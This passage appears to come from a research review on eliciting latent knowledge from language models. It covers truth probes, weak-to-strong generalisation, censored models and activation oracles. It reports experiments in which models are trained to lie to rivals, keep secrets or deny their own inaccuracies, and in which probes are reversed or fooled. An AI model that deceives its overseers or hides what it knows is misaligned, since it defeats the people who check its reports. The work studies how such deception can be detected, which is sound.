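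Jayabahu's September 2026 preprint, *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt gives a model the value of a secret flag, either 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one. It replies with a letter, and each prompt resets which letter means 0 and which means 1, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

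For an ally, the true value and the answer that the game requires are always equal, which Jayabahu calls "perfect aliasing". A developer who trained one probe for the truth and another for the required answer, using only allies, would give both the same labels and get the same probe twice. For a rival, the two values are always opposite, so a probe that ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly by the required answer ranks 90 per cent of them wrongly by the truth. Its two AUROCs, here 0.9 and 0.1, always add up to 1.

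Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game. The trained model answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A last-layer truth probe trained on allies and applied to rivals had an average AUROC of 0.006 over three training runs. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Neither conclusion follows, because the activations still contained the information and the first probe had almost perfectly reversed it. A second probe, trained on allies and rivals together, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

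Probes trained only on affirmative statements similarly gave reversed scores on negated ones. When a probe is trained only on allies, the truth and the required answer fit the labels equally well. If the probe relies more on the required answer, its scores are reversed for rivals. If the training set also includes correctly labelled rivals, relying on the required answer produces errors during training.

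The second probe hadn't simply learned to reverse the first, because its training set included both allies and non-allies, and reversal would have given wrong answers about allies. Nor could the probe have succeeded by reading only the required answer and whether the speaker was an ally. No weighted sum of those two features can reverse the answer for one kind of speaker and not the other. Some direction in the activations must therefore have tracked the true value more directly.

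The location of the failure fits what Mallen and colleagues found. In the models where the probe reversed at the last layer, a probe trained on allies still ranked the true value perfectly at some earlier layer. In one run with Gemma, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 at layer 27. Choosing an earlier layer would have avoided the problem, but nothing in the ally data showed that the last layer was unsafe.

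In a second experiment, Jayabahu used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, without further training, and gave it 15 different instructions for dealing with rivals. Under one instruction, a probe trained on that instruction's ally trials was nearly always wrong about rivals, scoring 0.080. A probe trained on allies under a different instruction was nearly always right about the same rivals, scoring 0.986. Both probes were 100 per cent accurate on held-out ally trials, so testing them on trusted cases like these could not have shown which one to use.

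A developer should sometimes train a new probe instead of keeping an old one. When Jayabahu moved probes to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the value, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

Several limits apply to the recovery itself:

- The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, roughly 700 instead of 350. Jayabahu didn't compare them at equal sizes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.
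- The prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In the version where the model has to compare two numbers to find the value, the probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But the models were less reliable there, and one answered falsely on only about 55 per cent of rival trials.
- A readable value isn't necessarily one that the model uses. Pushing Gemma's activations along the recovered direction made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful.

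The most serious limit for ELK is that the remedy needs labelled examples of the model answering falsely. Developers can sometimes get these by instructing or training a model to give false answers to questions whose answers they can check. But they can't label deception they haven't detected, and deception they induce may differ from deception that arises on its own.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the difference matters. Jayabahu cites work by Panfilov and colleagues, who trained probes on models instructed to deceive and applied them to models that deceived without instruction. The probes worked on one model and failed on another. Taufeeque and colleagues found that after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, deception probes trained in other domains had an average AUROC of only 0.376, while probes trained in the same domain remained effective. Aliasing could produce a score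 below 0.5, but Jayabahu didn't reproduce these experiments and doesn't claim that aliasing caused their results. The representations may also have changed during training.

### How close are planted errors to knowledge nobody has?

Every test of this kind has to use knowledge that people already have. Experimenters can still imitate the vault owner's position to varying degrees, but these experiments leave out some of its hardest features.

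None of the tests involves a concept as unfamiliar as the undiscovered fact about transistors, which people would have no word for and the reporter couldn't readily translate. The base models learned from text in which people discuss cities, sums and reviews, so they probably represent the answers in human terms. Roger and colleagues wrote all the tampering commands by hand, and a programmer could understand any of them. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that their models generally can't produce output that people would find hard to evaluate.

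The hard questions are also fairly similar to the easy ones. Adding larger numbers, for example, is the same task with more steps. In Christiano's grid, this extends one column instead of filling in a new one. Mallen and colleagues found that most of their measures of difficulty predicted the models' accuracy only modestly, and a city's population barely predicted it. The step from easy to hard may therefore have been small for some of the models.

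Using Bob's name to mark the contexts in which the model gives wrong answers is another simplification. The model has learned a separate habit for each name, but a real system might use a single procedure everywhere that matches the truth on every case people can check and departs from it only on the others. Such a system wouldn't be following the truth even in trusted contexts, where its procedure would only happen to agree with it. Mallen and colleagues raise this possibility and say that their experiments don't focus on it.

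The experiment also cannot distinguish a truthful reporter from a human simulator, because Mallen and colleagues trained the models to answer correctly for Alice on hard questions as well as easy ones. A probe that reads what Alice would say therefore gives the same answer as a probe that reads the truth on every test question, including Bob's. The people who label the vault's cases are right about the easy ones, as Alice is, but wrong about some of the hard ones. The 75 per cent figure is good evidence that a probe can avoid following the model's output, but it provides no evidence that the probe would avoid following the labeller's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues have shown that probes can pick up a named person's opinion.

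A closer test would make Alice fallible. Experimenters could train a model in which she answers easy questions correctly and makes predictable mistakes on hard ones, while a third character always answers correctly, so that the model has to keep track of the truth. They would train the probe on Alice's easy questions, then check whether its outputs on the hard ones matched her answers or the correct ones. Mallen and colleagues suggest a more natural version, in which a model learns from ordinary human feedback that contains mistakes, with nothing in the prompt to show which labels are unreliable. The reporter would have to catch the cases where the model repeats a mistake from its training.

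## Does fine-tuning a model to answer carry over to questions nobody can check?

Developers can use the language model as its own reporter, without a separate probe, by fine-tuning it on questions that people have answered and then asking it new ones. A linear probe only reads the model's activations, while fine-tuning also changes the computation that produces them. This gives training more ways to bring out the model's latent knowledge, but also to teach it the labellers' habits.

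### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, substituted a small language model for a fallible human labeller. They fine-tuned this model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They used the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where the student did better than the teacher. They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, the same kind of measure Mallen and colleagues used for probes. Here the floor is the teacher's accuracy, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after fine-tuning on correct answers.

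The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20 per cent even with very weak teachers, and often over 50 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest teacher and largest student |
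| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40 per cent when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each teaching a larger one, helped |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10 per cent, and almost never over 20 | No method came close to closing the gap |

The students were nearly always more accurate than their teachers, which is better than we would expect from the argument about wrong labels. Copying the teacher's mistakes would have lowered a student's loss, just as copying people's mistakes lowers a human simulator's loss.

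One reason is that training was short. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data the student would imitate its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. Even in their short runs, the accuracy of students much larger than their teachers often rose and then fell before they had gone through the data once. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers to check the student against.

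The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right. If a teacher is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 80, at least ten of those agreements must be copied mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

The confidence method adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the labels. Students trained this way copied fewer mistakes from the labels, and on some tasks their answers matched the truth better than they matched the labels. But the method only helps if the student's confident answers are the true ones, and a model could be just as confident about what people would say.

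Burns and colleagues raise a related problem with their experiment. A large model may never have learned the features needed to predict a small model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. Imitating the labeller may therefore have been easier to avoid in this experiment than it will be when the labeller is a person.

They also warn that pretraining may have made the knowledge unusually easy to elicit, because the models had learned from text in which people do these tasks well. On many of the language tasks they checked, giving the largest models five correctly answered examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so these models could already express that knowledge in words. They can probably also express what they know about which answers people prefer. Chess is a partial exception, because a model can write a move in standard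 notation but may not be able to say what makes the move good. Recovery was lower on chess than on the language questions and lower still on preferences, so ease of expression can't be the only thing that affects it.

### Which mistakes does a student inherit?

Theorists have since proposed several reasons why a student can beat its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: the student can represent more than the teacher, is regularised more strongly, or stops training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper also studies the number of examples the teacher labels when teacher and student are the same kind of simple model and the student trains to the end.

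According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the teacher's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest. So a labeller who makes random mistakes can be a better teacher than one whose mistakes are fewer but follow a rule, because a capable student may learn the rule. The human simulator is the extreme case, since it inherits every systematic error.

Another theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives upper and lower bounds on the strong student's error. It concludes that the weak teacher must itself generalise well and that developers should avoid training the student for too long.

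The labeller's mistakes may do more harm when the cases change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that under a distribution shift, plain fine-tuning often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers. Their method uses several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It beat the alternatives by more than 30 per cent on shifted data, and gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. *Trust Functions* (2026) similarly learns which individual labels to trust. Both methods need some labels to be right where others are wrong, so if the same fake screen fools everyone watching the vault, no weighting of their labels will reveal the theft.

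### Training on easy questions only

Instead of collecting unreliable labels for hard cases, a developer can leave those cases out and train only on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this mainly on Llama 2 70B, with school and college science questions, general-knowledge trivia and mathematical word problems. They divided the questions into easy and hard in seven ways, including school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then compared three scores on the hard questions:

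supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

"Easy" and "hard" are the model's scores after training on easy or hard questions. "Untrained" is the same model's score without any examples. This is a stricter baseline than a weak teacher's score if the large model already does better than the teacher.

Training on easy questions usually recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. In some experiments, training meant only putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. In others, it meant fitting a linear classifier or adjusting the model's weights, with only 160 examples. When 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong, the model did better on hard science questions after training on easy questions than after training on hard ones.

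The benefit shrank as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade tests recovered 74 per cent of the gap, and examples from third-grade tests recovered 57 per cent.

Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to answer according to what its activations represent as true. That would be what optimists about generalisation hoped for, but people had already answered every question in the study, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining. All of the knowledge could have come from textbooks, so it was certainly expressible in human language. Hase and colleagues say their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable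 labels.

How well training carries over also depends on what the model is trained to do. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned to produce solutions to easy problems often fail on hard ones, while models trained to judge solutions carry over better. A judge trained on mathematics problems of levels 1 to 3 could guide the training of a solver on harder problems, and that solver could outperform one given ordinary training on all five levels. A reporter is closer to the judge than to the solver, because it has to say whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, not devise one. But this evidence also comes from problems that people know how to solve.

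### A less favourable test

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got weaker results. They defined difficulty by how thousands of language models had scored on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The model has a 50 per cent chance of being right when the two are equal, and about a 73 per cent chance when θ is one unit higher than β. Kordi and colleagues estimated both numbers from the recorded answers. They then sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty and fine-tuned seven models of up to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time.

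Training on questions from one difficulty group sometimes helped on other groups, mostly neighbouring ones. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and in some cases the model did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on only easy or only hard questions did not give consistent gains across the whole range.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent untrained, 65 after training on easy questions and 66 after training on hard ones. Training on easy questions recovers 83 per cent of the supervision gap, which is the six-point gain from training on hard ones, but it adds only five points. Kordi and colleagues also started with models already tuned to follow instructions, so there may have been less knowledge left for fine-tuning to bring out.

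They also found that questions that are hard for people are mostly not the ones that are hard for language models. The strongest correlation, between the length of an answer and its difficulty for models, was 0.56 on one set of mathematics problems, and many of the others were close to zero or negative. This may help to explain the earlier success. If questions that people find easy include many that models find hard, a model trained on them has already met some hard cases, and the step to questions people find hard may be small for it. (The two kinds of difficulty can't be wholly unrelated, since the models in the earlier study did get worse as questions got harder for people.)

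This is somewhat encouraging for ELK, because the vault's owner labels cases that people find easy. But a drop in accuracy on hard questions may only mean that the model doesn't know the answers, and neither study compares the model's answers with what its activations represent. Neither measure of difficulty identifies the cases that matter most for the vault, where the evidence looks clear to people but is misleading.

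### Training on answers that fit together

Another approach uses no outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a model label a set of questions so that each label is easy to predict from the others, and then fine-tune the model on the result. Their search maximises

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other questions and labels) − number of contradictions

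where P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to label yᵢ for question xᵢ, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is high when all the labels seem to follow one concept. Alone, it would reward labelling everything "true", so the second part counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled true.

The search usually starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps a change that raises the score, and keeps one that lowers the score by d with probability e^(−d/T), which lets it recover from a poor start. T shrinks during the search, so the search becomes less likely to keep a change that lowers the score. A change that lowers it by 1 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept when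 T is 2 and a 14 per cent chance when T is 0.5.

This matched fine-tuning on correct labels for mathematical solutions and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that gave popular answers would do badly on TruthfulQA, so the search had found something closer to truth than to common belief. But the right answers to these questions are also widely published, so the labels fit what a well-informed person would say just as well as they fit the truth.

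Wen and colleagues also tried a task at which language models are better than people. The model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to say which the man wrote. People were right 60 per cent of the time. The model reached 80 per cent, the same as when it was trained on correct labels, but it did worse when trained on human labels. Of all the tasks in these fine-tuning experiments, this one comes closest to testing knowledge that people lack, since few people could describe the patterns in style that the model relies on. But the model had no unfamiliar concept to translate, because the answer is an ordinary word and pretraining text often shows who wrote what.

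The method also worked for training a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant trained with the method's labels matched one trained with human labels on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

The method fails when the concept people want isn't prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the question indicated that the sun mattered.

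*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both the success and the failure. It treats consistency as a regulariser taken from the pretrained model. The more probable a set of answers is jointly under that model, the shorter its description, so the search favours whatever rule pretraining has made simple. That rule will often be to give the true answer for questions people discuss, but for questions nobody can check, "what an expert would say" may have a shorter description than "what is the case", and its answers contradict each other no more often than true answers do.

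### When the consistent answer is the wrong one

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such cases. They tested probes, including ones trained on easy labelled comparisons of numbers. They also tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' search that needs less compute and repeatedly puts the model's own labels back into its prompt. They did not test fine-tuning, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. They compared each method on ordinary datasets and on ones closer to real uses.

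In one test, the prompt for a mathematics problem indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two. This suggests that a feature lowers accuracy more when it is more prominent to the model.

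Another test used political statements that each had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. A developer who saw only the answers could easily have mistaken them for judgements of fact, because they followed an orderly pattern.

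The methods also had trouble with rare cases. The researchers tested them on sequences of computer commands after training them on sets in which 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe, as might be true of a developer's real examples. No method that learned from those examples had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead reached 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

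The methods were also too confident about questions without a factual answer, giving political value judgements scores nearly as extreme as those for mathematical solutions. A reporter with this fault would give the vault's owner a firm "safe" or "stolen" when the predictor contained no answer. Combining several probes, or using consistency together with easy labels, helped in some tests but not reliably.

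All of these questions were in ordinary language, and people supplied the labels used to score the answers, except for the value judgements, which have no labels. The failures therefore don't come from knowledge that was hard to express. Canavan and colleagues warn that in real use, where no correct labels exist, such failures could go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

### Models that deny what they know

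Most experiments on dishonest models begin by training a model to lie. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used models that Chinese developers had already trained to avoid facts about censored subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often refuse to discuss such subjects or make false claims about them, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have at least some of the facts.

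The researchers chose 90 test questions that often produced false answers and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. They asked each question ten times. Another model then checked which facts the answers stated correctly and which they contradicted. The main tests used two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters.

- **Plain continuation.** The researchers dropped the usual chat format and wrote the start of a document about a censored AI system, ending at the point where an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer.
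- **Examples in the prompt.** They put 16 of the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions before the censored question.
- **Steering.** They pushed the activations along a direction that separates honest from dishonest contexts.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** They trained the model on conversations about unrelated subjects. An assistant first answers a question, sometimes deceptively, and the user asks whether the answer was honest. The model learns to answer this second question truthfully.
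- **Instruction.** They told the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.

The table gives the percentage of facts that came out correct over the ten answers, and the percentage of individual answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Facts, 32B | False answers, 32B | Facts, 8B | False answers, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 37 | 26 | 45 |
| Plain continuation | 85 | 17 | 61 | 29 |
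| Examples in the prompt | 86 | 21 | 50 | 48 |
| Steering | 85 | 25 | 40 | 46 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77 | 33 | 73 | 37 |
| Instruction | 76 | 35 | 27 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 98 | 4 | 98 | 4 |

Honesty fine-tuning nearly tripled the number of facts the smaller model gave about the censored subjects, though the training conversations had nothing to do with them. The facts must therefore have been in the model already. Honesty carried over from labelled subjects to an unlabelled one, as Christiano hoped it would when he laid out his grid of question types. But more than a third of the smaller model's answers still contained a falsehood, and the same training had much less effect on the larger model.

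It is also unclear how much of the gain came from learning to be honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of chat examples, also made the models more truthful, though less so than honesty data did. Most of that benefit disappeared when DeepSeek, a censored model, rewrote the Alpaca answers. Random chat examples in the prompt also helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the methods work by weakening the model's ability to hide information. This would help with a model that has learned to suppress an answer, but not with a human simulator, which doesn't suppress answers.

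The researchers also chose the best version of each method by testing it on ten other questions about censored subjects. This helped only a little, but they couldn't run such a test for undetectable tampering.

Plain continuation and examples in the prompt also worked on much larger models. For DeepSeek-R1, plain continuation raised the share of facts from 26 to 87 per cent and cut the share of answers with a falsehood from 38 to 6 per cent. Examples in the prompt raised the share of facts to 92 per cent and cut the share of answers with a falsehood to 13 per cent. No method removed falsehoods entirely from any model.

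Detecting the false answers was easier than preventing them. The researchers showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers, was 86 per cent for the larger model and 83 for the smaller, compared with 92 and 96 for GPT-4.1 mini. When asked directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate, the smaller model scored only 34 per cent, worse than guessing. The models had apparently learned to deny their own inaccuracies more than to misjudge the subject.

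Linear probes did fairly well without any training on censored subjects. They learned from pairs in which the same true statement followed either an instruction to be accurate or an instruction to be inaccurate. Their balanced accuracy was 71 per cent on the larger model and 83 per cent on the smaller. The average for the larger model hides a serious fault, because the probe flagged 86 per cent of the false answers but also 43 per cent of the true ones. At that rate, an owner who rejected every flagged plan would reject nearly half of the good ones.

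Censorship is a more natural test than a planted lie, but it is easier than ELK in one important way, because these models learned the facts about Tiananmen Square from sentences people wrote. Later training discouraged them from repeating those sentences, but they still did some of the time. A predictor that had learned how a plan corrupts the camera without reading about it might never have represented this in words, so training it to stop withholding information wouldn't be enough to produce an explanation.

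## Can a language model learn to report what another model's activations contain?

Christiano and colleagues imagined a reporter that reads a model's activations and answers questions in words. Linear probes and fine-tuned models don't quite fit that description. Since 2024, researchers have come closer by training one language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which it receives as part of its prompt.

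Pan, Chen and Steinhardt called this task LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains where its labels come from. An off-the-shelf language model writes a "control prompt", such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, which is meant to give the activations of the model being studied (the target) some property. It also writes a question and answer about that property. The target processes the prompt, and a second model learns to answer the question from the target's activations. Nobody has to interpret the activations to produce the label, because the answer is already in the prompt.

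Researchers had tested such readers only on material close to their training data. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained more general readers and tested them on information that the target model had learned in fine-tuning but that wasn't in its prompt.

### How an Activation Oracle works

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer has processed this prompt, the method adds one of the target's vectors, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, at each placeholder:

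h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 10), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, including differences between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with the target's vector, as LatentQA does, but the activations at the placeholders then grew 100,000-fold during training.

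The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about an assistant's instructions | 64,000 | The LatentQA data |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive, in the past tense or true | 336,000 | Seven existing labelled datasets |
| Predict the words just before or after the activations | 600,000 | The text itself |

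Training on more varied tasks helped. Training on all three tasks gave the best result in ten of the 12 combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Adding a task also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison on Qwen3 8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. The mixture that included word prediction still did better on most tests, although it contained fewer questions and answers. Using all one million examples improved the results further.

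### Information planted by fine-tuning

The oracle was trained only on the original model's activations, but the main tests used activations from fine-tuned versions of that model. Some of these versions had been trained to keep a secret. Twenty played Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a word but never says it. Others answered as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, but denied having any information about the user's gender. Another followed encoded instructions in its prompt and wouldn't reveal their contents.

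The table compares the oracle with other methods that use activations. The first three rows compare it with the best earlier methods, which researchers had tuned separately for each secret. For the facts about invented people, the comparison is with an untrained copy of the target that receives the same activations.

| Planted information | Other method | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 4% | 21% |
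| Encoded instruction | 52% | 59% |
| User's gender | Lower than the oracle | About 97% |
| Subject of harmful advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |
| Facts about invented people | About 5% | About 14% |

For the harmful advice, the oracle received the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to work out what had changed. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so 2 was close to the highest score available.

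Some secrets were easy to get without reading activations. The best such method, which had the model continue a sentence that began "The secret is", beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

The best test of whether the oracle reads more than the prompt uses facts about invented people. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 such people, including Maria Silva, each with a favourite food, sport, country and so on. They shuffled these facts so that none could be guessed from a name. They then gave the target only the text "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle to name her favourite food from the target's activations.

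The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent of these right, though varied training made no clear difference to its score. The 14 per cent for the other models is low, but nobody knows how much of the relevant information the activations contained. On a similar dataset, linear probes trained on the answers reached only 25 per cent accuracy. The fine-tuned models answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but only about 55 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the same facts. On the yes-or-no questions, the oracles for two of the models did better than those models themselves.

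To make the oracle, the researchers in all of these tests used a copy of the target from before it learned the secret. The SmartVault's owner would have no such copy if the predictor had learned about tampering gradually throughout its training.

### Recovering the prompt

An oracle can answer many questions without using anything the target has inferred. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt, the oracle can do so and then answer from the prompt as any capable language model would. Researchers call this text inversion. In the SmartVault, an oracle that answered from the recovered footage and actions would be a human simulator.

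In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers trained on LatentQA data use anything beyond the text, using six sets of simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. A reader with access to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B got 64 per cent right on average, as did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and gave the reconstruction to the ordinary copy, which again averaged about 64 per cent. Good results on these facts therefore can't show that a reader uses anything beyond the text.

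Li and colleagues designed the test with invented people so that a reader could not answer from facts learned in its own training. A LatentQA reader named the right country 72 per cent of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, but only 3 per cent of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts. With invented countries, foods and sports, it scored zero on every question. On the shuffled facts, its answers fitted the stereotypes better than they fitted what the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. Karvonen and colleagues later built their own version of the test and got higher scores, which suggests that broader training reduces this problem, although the two datasets differ.

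In a reversed test, Li and colleagues taught the invented biographies to the reader instead of the target. A faithful translation would have contained none of these facts, but the reader still gave the "right" answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers in this set, so guessing could account for the lower figures but probably not the higher ones. In the vault, the same fault would give the owner a definite answer about the diamond when the predictor had computed nothing about it.

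Some of these problems may come from weak implementations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model, though Li and colleagues trained working readers on LatentQA's data.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful during training. They had another language model split each of the target's own chains of thought into two parts and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first, but might be answerable from the activations. The labels therefore came from what the target went on to write. This change raised their overall score from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance, which was the largest gain from any single change. Together with other changes, such as reading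 five layers at once, it brought the score to 0.44.

One test gives the oracle activations from identical words in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. The improved oracle did much better on this test, which shows that it uses more than the words at those positions. But the activations also carry information about the earlier text, so an oracle could pass by recovering that context.

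A more direct control is to train a model on the same questions with the full text and no activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this early in their project, and the model performed similarly to the oracle, but they were too unsure of the result to offer it as strong evidence. Another test asked why the target model was about to backtrack. The original oracle scored 2.1 out of 5 with the last 50 activations, and the target model itself scored slightly lower when given the full text. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained for a single narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it.

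### False and vague answers

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess wrong, and that training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found this a serious problem in practice. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made them up. An earlier account of the work, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports some signal on tasks close to the training data but little success on safety-relevant ones.

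Part of the apparent failure came from the scoring. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, which means it could tell the cases apart but its threshold for answering "Yes" was wrong.

For open questions, they suggest asking several times and keeping only answers that agree. On the Taboo game, a single answer was right 47 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept only cases where at least eight answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94 per cent, but only 19 per cent of cases met that threshold. An owner could treat the other 81 per cent as unanswered. Requiring agreement removes errors that vary between attempts, but a human simulator would give the same wrong answer all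 ten times.

### Training by reconstruction

Labels limit what a reader can learn, because researchers have to know what the activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the labels with a requirement to reconstruct the activations. A "verbaliser" turns one activation vector into a short passage of English. A "reconstructor" sees only the passage and tries to recover the vector. Both start as copies of the target, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the vector comes from. The researchers measure success by

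share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Scoring the verbaliser on reconstruction should reward it for mentioning anything that matters to the activation, even if a person could not have noticed it. If a predictor represents tampering that nobody can see in the footage, a passage that leaves out the tampering should give a worse reconstruction. Training would then favour a direct translator over a human simulator without needing better labels.

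In practice the verbaliser starts with labels. At first it produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on passages by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the text and imagined what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbaliser therefore begins by imitating an outside reader. These passages alone explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance. Training by reconstruction improves on them, with a penalty that helps keep the passages readable.

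A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the passage states what the activation contains. The two models could develop a private code, as could some of the reporters in the ELK prize discussions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the passages, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the passages.

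The verbaliser could also quote the prompt and leave the reconstructor to work out the activations from the quoted text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied a version that reads activations from 12 positions. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the prompt, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, with no description, explained 64 per cent of the variance, compared with about 80 per cent for the full system. The paper does not treat this as a major problem at present, because the system's scores on other tests held up.

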